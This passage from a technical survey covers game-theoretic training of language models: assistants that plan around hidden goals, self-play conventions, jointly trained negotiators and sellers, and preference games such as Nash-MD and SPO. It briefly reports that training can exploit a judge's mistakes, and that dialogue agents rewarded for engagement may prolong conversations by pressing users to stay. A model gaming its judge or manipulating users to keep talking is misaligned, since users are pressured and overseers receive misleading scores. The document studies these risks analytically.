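An assistant trained with PPO could easily build a house when it had the plan, but it helped little without one. The shared reward includes points for the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. A guess that is right 40 per cent of the time loses 0.2 points on average, so an assistant that cannot yet predict the house does better by leaving the blocks alone, which is almost exactly what the PPO assistant learned to do.

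AssistanceZero's network predicts rewards and the human's next actions. It uses these predictions to choose its own actions through a tree search like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. A simulated builder working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the house and took 200 actions to place or break blocks. With the best PPO assistant, the pair completed 74.1 per cent and the builder took 191 of these actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8 per cent and the builder took 158, about a fifth fewer than alone.

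Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with a pipeline modelled on pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Human participants found AssistanceZero considerably more helpful than that assistant and nearly as helpful as an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

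This is good evidence that planning around a hidden goal can improve on imitation, but weaker evidence about chat assistants, because the pipeline in this comparison had no counterpart to RLHF and a program can check every block against the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, but nobody has an equivalent for a request such as "help me word this apology".

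### Conventions that people do not share

AssistanceZero was trained with a fixed model of the human. If both players learn, they can get higher rewards by adapting to each other in ways that no real person would follow. Laidlaw and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Carroll and others, warn that an assistant that misunderstands human communication may do badly with real people.

The cooking game Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen, illustrates the problem. In an invented example, two cooks meet in a narrow passage. If both keep to their own right or both to their own left, they pass and earn 1; otherwise they collide and earn 0. Suppose people keep right 90 per cent of the time. Two copies of a program that train together from scratch are as likely to settle on the left as on the right, because both conventions earn 1. A program that has learned to keep left then earns only 0.1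 on average with a person. More self-play would not help, because the program already gets a perfect score with its copy.

One remedy is to clone human behaviour first and penalise each player for departing from the clone. Write $\tau(a)$ for the clone's probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the expected reward against the current partner and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. By the same derivation as for RLHF, the best reply is

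$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the best reply to a partner who always keeps left is to keep right 55 per cent of the time. That gives the partner a reason to keep right more often too, and both end up keeping right about 98 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best reply to the same partner is to keep right 0.04 per cent of the time, so the players stay with the wrong convention. To prevent this, the penalty must outweigh what the players gain by agreeing with each other.

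Diplomacy, a board game in which players need allies, poses a harder version of the same problem. A program that has only played itself could treat a move as an offer of peace when human players would see it as an attack. Cloning human play can teach the program what the move usually means to people, and further training or search can then improve its strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues' best simulated builders also combined tree search with imitation, using a method called piKL.

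Ordinary RLHF anchors only the assistant in this way, because the user's policy never changes. When the user's policy is also trained, it needs its own anchor. AdvGame anchors each player with a penalty, and Paulus and colleagues explain that these penalties keep both models close to readable text.

The strictest way to keep a simulated user close to human behaviour is to clone it from human data and then stop training it. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) cloned players of an online game from a dataset of 3.4 million of their conversations with game characters. They then froze the clone and trained the game characters to keep it talking. The reward for each reply is 1 minus the probability that the simulated player leaves. The researchers scale up that probability as training proceeds, so the same reply gets a lower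 reward later on. Freezing the clone keeps its language realistic, but a person's willingness to continue is a poor measure of what they get from the conversation. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may prolong dialogue by repeating questions or pressing the user to stay.

### Players with separate interests

In many conversations, the two sides' goals partly align and partly conflict. A salesperson and a customer may both gain from a sale but disagree about the price.

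In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues train a separate model for each role, with its own reward. They argue that an agent trained against a fixed partner learns that partner's peculiarities, and they measure the resulting loss as

$$\Delta=J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{deploy}},$$

the agent's expected reward with its training partner minus its expected reward with new ones. To reduce this loss, both roles learn together. In some of the training conversations, one of them faces an older version of the other, which makes it harder to specialise in the partner's latest habits.

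One test is a negotiation in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro reached agreement with it in 86.4 per cent of negotiations, but with a copy of itself in only 46.2 per cent. The better of the two jointly trained agents reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4 per cent, although it had never trained with that model. Its average share of the agreed deals was slightly smaller than the first agent's (0.575 against 0.612), but its average across all negotiations, with failures counted as zero, was higher (about 0.57 against 0.53).

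Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that joint training avoids the collapse, because their agents do about as well with outside models as with each other. But the agents also did worse with copies of themselves, with agreement falling from 97 to about 71 per cent. Joint training seems to have reduced the problem but not removed it.

In the other test, a sales agent tries to persuade a customer to accept a follow-up contact. The sales agent is rewarded mainly for the outcome of the call, and the customer is rewarded for behaving realistically and deciding rationally. The jointly trained sales agent scored 89.6 per cent on the main measure of success, compared with 84.6 per cent for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. This is evidence of better selling, but it provides little evidence that the agent helps customers more, because neither reward directly measures whether the customer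 benefits from the call.

Giving each player its own reward can also leave both worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so a learner that treats the other player as part of the environment moves towards defection. Two such learners end up with 1 each rather than 3. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they trained several open models on repeated versions of this game and on two games about dividing goods. The models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning on each player's own reward made them greedy.

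Rewarding both players for the sum of their payoffs creates the opposite weakness. Against a defector, cooperating produces a total of 5 and defecting a total of 2, so an agent that maximises the sum keeps cooperating and gets nothing. Piche and colleagues instead use Advantage Alignment, which changes the weight that the policy gradient gives to an action. Write $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ for how much better than average the action at step $t$ is for player 1 and for player 2. Apart from an overall discount, player 1's weight becomes

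$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well player 1 has done recently. Suppose that cooperating costs player 1 one point and gives player 2 two points. Ignoring discounts and setting $\beta=1$, the weight on cooperating is $-1+2\times1=1$ if the sum is 1, and $-1+2\times(-1)=-3$ if it is −1. Player 1 therefore learns to help after it has done well and to stop helping after it has done badly.

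Agents trained this way earned higher joint payoffs and resisted greedy opponents, but greedy agents exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than most in the study, when it used little reasoning. The method requires the other player's advantages during training. Developers have these when both players are models with known payoffs, but not when one is a real user.

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) specifies payoffs for both the user and the assistant in advance, but trains only the assistant. The user's welfare $U$ gives a weight of 50 per cent to answer quality, 20 per cent to brevity and 30 per cent to speed. The model's welfare $L$ gives 40 per cent to answer quality, 20 per cent to brevity and 40 per cent to a score for reasoning about the conversation as a game. The reward is $\sqrt{UL}$, which favours balance between the two. Welfare values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward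 of 0.3, while 0.5 for each gives 0.5.

Before answering, the assistant writes a table of payoffs for what it and the user might do next, and picks the combination with the highest joint welfare. Zhu and colleagues report that satisfaction rose by 11.3 per cent in a user study. This gain is hard to credit to game theory because the reward also favours good, short and quick answers. The model's "welfare" is partly a score for using the required format, and does not represent an interest that could conflict with the user's.

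It is also doubtful that Zhu and colleagues' motivating example is a prisoner's dilemma, as they call it. A vague question followed by a direct answer gives each side 1, while a detailed question followed by an answer and a further question gives each side 3. They describe the second outcome as the best for both sides. If nobody can get more than 3, neither side gains by leaving that outcome, so it is an equilibrium too. The two sides then have a coordination problem, like the two people choosing between French and English, and a clarifying question may be enough to solve it.

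### Why conversation is not like Go

Liu and colleagues see training both players as a natural route to superhuman ability and point to AlphaZero, which surpassed the best human Go players through self-play. They leave open whether an equilibrium between user and assistant would be superhuman. Two properties of Go suggest the comparison is weak.

The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, but an open conversation is scored only by a judge, usually another model. Training can exploit the judge's mistakes, just as it can exploit the reward model's mistakes in RLHF. The comparison of judges in AdvGame fits this concern. Training curves looked better with the judge that scored answers one at a time, but the resulting assistant was much less safe in independent tests. Scores from different judges are not comparable, however. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model limits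 how capable the players can become.

Go is also a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, all equilibria have the same value, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value against any opponent. A program that finds such a policy by playing itself therefore has the same guarantee against people. Other games lack this guarantee. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is worse for both players than cooperation. The cook that learned to keep left was in equilibrium with its copy, but that did not ensure it would work well with a person.

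Liu and colleagues ask whether two players could learn human-level language from nothing, given an "omniscient" reward model. Suppose a user has one of ten wishes and can send one of ten messages. There are $10!$, or 3,628,800, ways to match messages to wishes, and each lets the assistant fulfil the wish every time. A reward that depends only on whether the user gets what they want is therefore the same for English as for the other codes, however accurate it is. To learn a language that anyone else understands, the players need human text or a reward for using it.

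Reliable scoring does not guarantee progress either. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models by self-play on language games whose rules determine the winner. In a negotiation game, the reward rose during training while the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Games between the two sides had come to end the same way nearly every time, which left the policy gradient with almost nothing to reinforce.

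Their remedy detects when results have stopped varying, then gives more weight to rare outcomes and less to the usual one. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way won 32 per cent of its negotiation games against three commercial models, compared with 21 per cent for the best earlier method.

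## Preference training as a game between two policies

Self-play has a second meaning in language model training, in which the players are two candidate policies for the assistant that answer the same prompt. The first policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers its answer to the second policy's. The user writes the prompt before the game starts and is not a player.

For a given prompt, $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Its average when $y$ comes from policy $\pi$ and $y'$ from policy $\pi'$ is $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$, which is the payoff to $\pi$. The payoff to $\pi'$ is $1-\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$, so one policy's gain is the other's loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and others with first posing preference learning as a game of this kind. The reason to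 use a game is that a reward model forces all answers into a single ranking, which raters' preferences may not fit.

### Why one score can fail

Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A reward that reproduced these majorities would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are added up.

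With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives every answer the same score. It therefore predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, when the true chance for one of them is 67 per cent. If the sample is slightly unbalanced, one answer gets a slightly higher score than the others. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then trains the policy to give that answer every time, although two thirds of the raters prefer one of the other answers to it.

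At the equilibrium of the preference game, both policies give answers A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this mix, A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, so its win rate is $(1/2+2/3+1/3)/3=1/2$. The same holds for B and C, so no policy can win more than half the time against the equal mix.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a similar population with three types of people. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, their formula gives an equilibrium that plays the three answers in the same proportions. The reward-maximising policy always gives the same answer, but that answer changes when the first type grows to just over a third of the population. They consider the equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of preferences.

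The equal mix shares satisfaction more evenly among the raters. If the model always answers A, rater 1 always gets their favourite and rater 2 always gets their least favourite. With the equal mix, each rater gets their favourite a third of the time, but the average rank of the answers is the same. Whichever answer the model draws, two of the three raters would still have preferred the same other answer.

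### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for each player's departure from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first policy tries to raise this quantity and the second tries to lower it. Without the penalties, there can be many equilibria. For example, if two answers tie with each other and beat all the others, any mix of the two is an equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalties make the objective strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, which leaves exactly one equilibrium, known in game theory as a quantal response equilibrium.

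With the opponent fixed at the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$, the best reply follows from the same derivation as in RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta}.$$

The win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward. In RLHF the reward function stays fixed while the policy improves, but here every change in the policy changes the win rates.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. An equilibrium of the game without penalties wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. With penalties, the definition of equilibrium gives only

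$$\mathcal P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a rival whose divergence is larger by 1 could win up to 60 per cent of the time.

### Why one policy is enough

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that training one model is enough for a game between two policies, because the players' roles are interchangeable. Suppose two copies of a policy play each other and use the same learning rule. Since $\mathcal P(y\succ y')=1-\mathcal P(y'\succ y)$, each copy faces the same problem and makes the same update. The copies therefore stay identical after every round, so there is no need to store the second one. This argument does not apply to the game between user and assistant, because their roles are not interchangeable.

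Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several answers from the current policy and has a preference model compare them. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an answer that wins six out of ten gets 0.6. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these rewards. For language models, this takes more computation than using a reward model, because comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements, while a reward model only has to produce eight scores.

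The proof requires a learning rule with "no regret", meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The average of the policies produced during training then approaches an equilibrium. For a version that chooses one action at a time, the error after $T$ rounds is at most $8H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/T}$, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. With answers of $H = 500$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|\mathcal A| = 100{,}000$, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 18 billion rounds. The theorem therefore establishes that the method converges to an equilibrium, but not how quickly a language model gets there.

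### One update step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the final policy converge instead of the average, by changing the opponent. Each step has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: $\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Find each answer's win rate against this mix, $\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)$.
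3. Reweight the mix by those win rates: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\mathcal P(y\succ\bar\pi_t)}$.

Take the three answers in the cycle, a reference that gives each a third of the time, $\beta=0.25$ and $\eta=2$. Suppose the current policy strongly favours A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mixed with the reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Win rate against the mix | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
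| Next policy | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

C gains more probability than B because it beats A, which is still the most common answer. Repeating the step brings the probability of each answer to one third. Without the pull towards the reference policy, the policy would keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,280 steps at $\beta=0.25$, and after about 800,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The proof assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities. For a neural network, they use a policy gradient that weights each answer by its probability of beating one sampled from the opponent, minus one half and minus the penalty.

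### A comparison with reward-based training

Munos and colleagues tested this version on summarisation, starting every run from the same fine-tuned model. They varied how much of the fine-tuned model went into the opponent, from none, which is plain self-play, to all of it, which is training against a fixed opponent. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results. The figures are percentages of comparisons won:

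| Weight of the fine-tuned model in the opponent | Against the fine-tuned model | Against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3 | 14.8 |

The best mixture clearly beat RLHF, but plain self-play did not. The results also rise and fall irregularly between weights of 0 and 0.5, so choosing the best of several runs probably overstates the method's advantage. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is better, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

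The last row is odd because a policy trained only to beat the fine-tuned model should, apart from the effect of the penalty, beat it more often than the others do, yet it did so least often. One possible reason is that once a policy wins almost every comparison, the remaining differences between its answers provide little to learn from. If so, a stronger opponent would help training whether or not preferences contain cycles.

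Swamy and colleagues tested preference cycles using three simulated groups of raters choosing among three options. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model settled on a single option, even though the researchers kept refitting the reward model to new comparisons. In simulated control tasks with a true reward, SPO did at least as well as training with a reward model. But when the researchers flipped some preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks because it had no learned model to average out the noise. They ran no experiments on language models.

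### Whether cycles are common enough to matter

The case for the game is much stronger if real preferences are often cyclic. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, cite a proof that preferences almost never fit a Bradley-Terry reward under the "impartial culture" assumption, in which each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking. But real raters agree far more than this assumption implies, and preferences can fail to fit Bradley-Terry without being cyclic.

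Even with random rankings, three raters produce a cycle over three answers in only 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. If each rater has a 50 per cent chance of using a shared ranking and otherwise ranks at random, the figure drops to 2.8 per cent. Cycles are more likely with more answers, but a cycle among bad answers hardly matters because the equilibrium gives those answers little or no probability.

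Munos and colleagues' own comparison of 14 models shows little sign of cycles. One model beat all 13 others. Three lower-ranked models did form a cycle, in which RLHF beat plain self-play, self-play beat a model averaged over training, and that model beat RLHF, but each won by only 51 to 49. The comparison is weak evidence about human preferences, because one language model judged every pair and the results are averaged over many prompts.

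If the cyclic part of preferences is small, the choice of method makes little difference. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a payoff $U$ that need not be a probability. If the payoff is exactly a difference of scores, $r(y)-r(y')$, the opponent's score does not affect which answer is best, and the game reduces to RLHF. They prove that when the payoff is close to such a difference, the first step of a natural algorithm for the game approximately recovers the RLHF policy, and the second adds the main correction for what a single score cannot express. Later steps change little. They also call the game's objective pessimistic, because it evaluates a policy against the worst possible opponent, and doubt that pessimism is always appropriate for a generative model.

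### What an equilibrium can guarantee

Shi and colleagues ask which properties of the equilibrium survive if the payoff is some function $\Psi$ of the preference probability. They assume that no two answers tie, and they leave out the KL penalty. A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. The equilibrium always selects this answer, when it exists, if and only if

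$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t\ge\tfrac12,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

A preference model can therefore predict a 90 per cent preference where the true figure is 60 per cent without doing any harm, as long as it identifies the majority preference correctly in every comparison.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural requirement is to stay within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. In the three-rater example, this set contains A, B and C, and would exclude a fourth answer that loses to all of them. For a $\Psi$ that is continuous at one half, staying within the set also requires $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$. In practice, the probability that the preference model gives to A over B, and the probability it gives to B over A when the two swap places, must sum to 1. Several preference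 models in use do not ensure this. For example, a model that gives 60 per cent to whichever answer comes first violates the condition, but averaging over both orders would fix it.

These guarantees do little for minorities because they concern majority preferences. Suppose 51 per cent of raters slightly prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and 49 per cent find the blunt one offensive. The blunt answer is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy without a penalty always gives it. Swamy and colleagues object to reward models because, when raters are evenly split, a small error can make the policy favour one side almost exclusively. A preference model that mistakes an even split for 51 to 49 has the same effect in this game.

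One might want the model to give the two answers 51 and 49 per cent of the time instead. Shi and colleagues call exact agreement with such a target *preference matching*. They prove that no smooth, learnable choice of $\Psi$ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target, even if preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model. A KL penalty spreads the probability, but how far depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy as well as on the raters' preferences.

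A more basic objection, which also applies to reward models, is that preferences oversimplify human values, since values can change and may not be comparable on one scale. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites this argument from Zhi-Xuan and others. Replacing a score with a win rate does not address the objection.

### Current methods and the missing user

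The August 2026 survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describes a move from training against a fixed opponent to self-play. It divides the self-play methods by which policy is guaranteed to converge. For SPO and successors such as SPPO and DNO, it is the average of all the policies in training. For Nash-MD and newer methods such as INPO and COMAL, it is the last policy, which is the one a developer would release. According to Sun and colleagues, INPO also minimises a loss directly on preference data, which saves the time spent estimating win rates. The survey finds stronger formal guarantees in preference learning than in much of the work on social interaction and long-term change.

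Those guarantees mostly concern single answers. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent, and the preference game usually does the same. As with any method that scores each response alone, the payoff for a clarifying question therefore does not include the user's reply.

The game can compare whole conversations instead. Swamy and colleagues define preferences over complete sequences of states and actions, and Munos and colleagues mention MTPO, an algorithm by Shani and others for multi-turn conversations. Training still needs a source of user messages, and the policy that produces them is part of the environment for both candidates. At equilibrium, no rival assistant can expect to win more than half of the comparisons, after allowing for any penalty. Because the user is not a player in this game, a customer may still gain by repeatedly asking for refunds.
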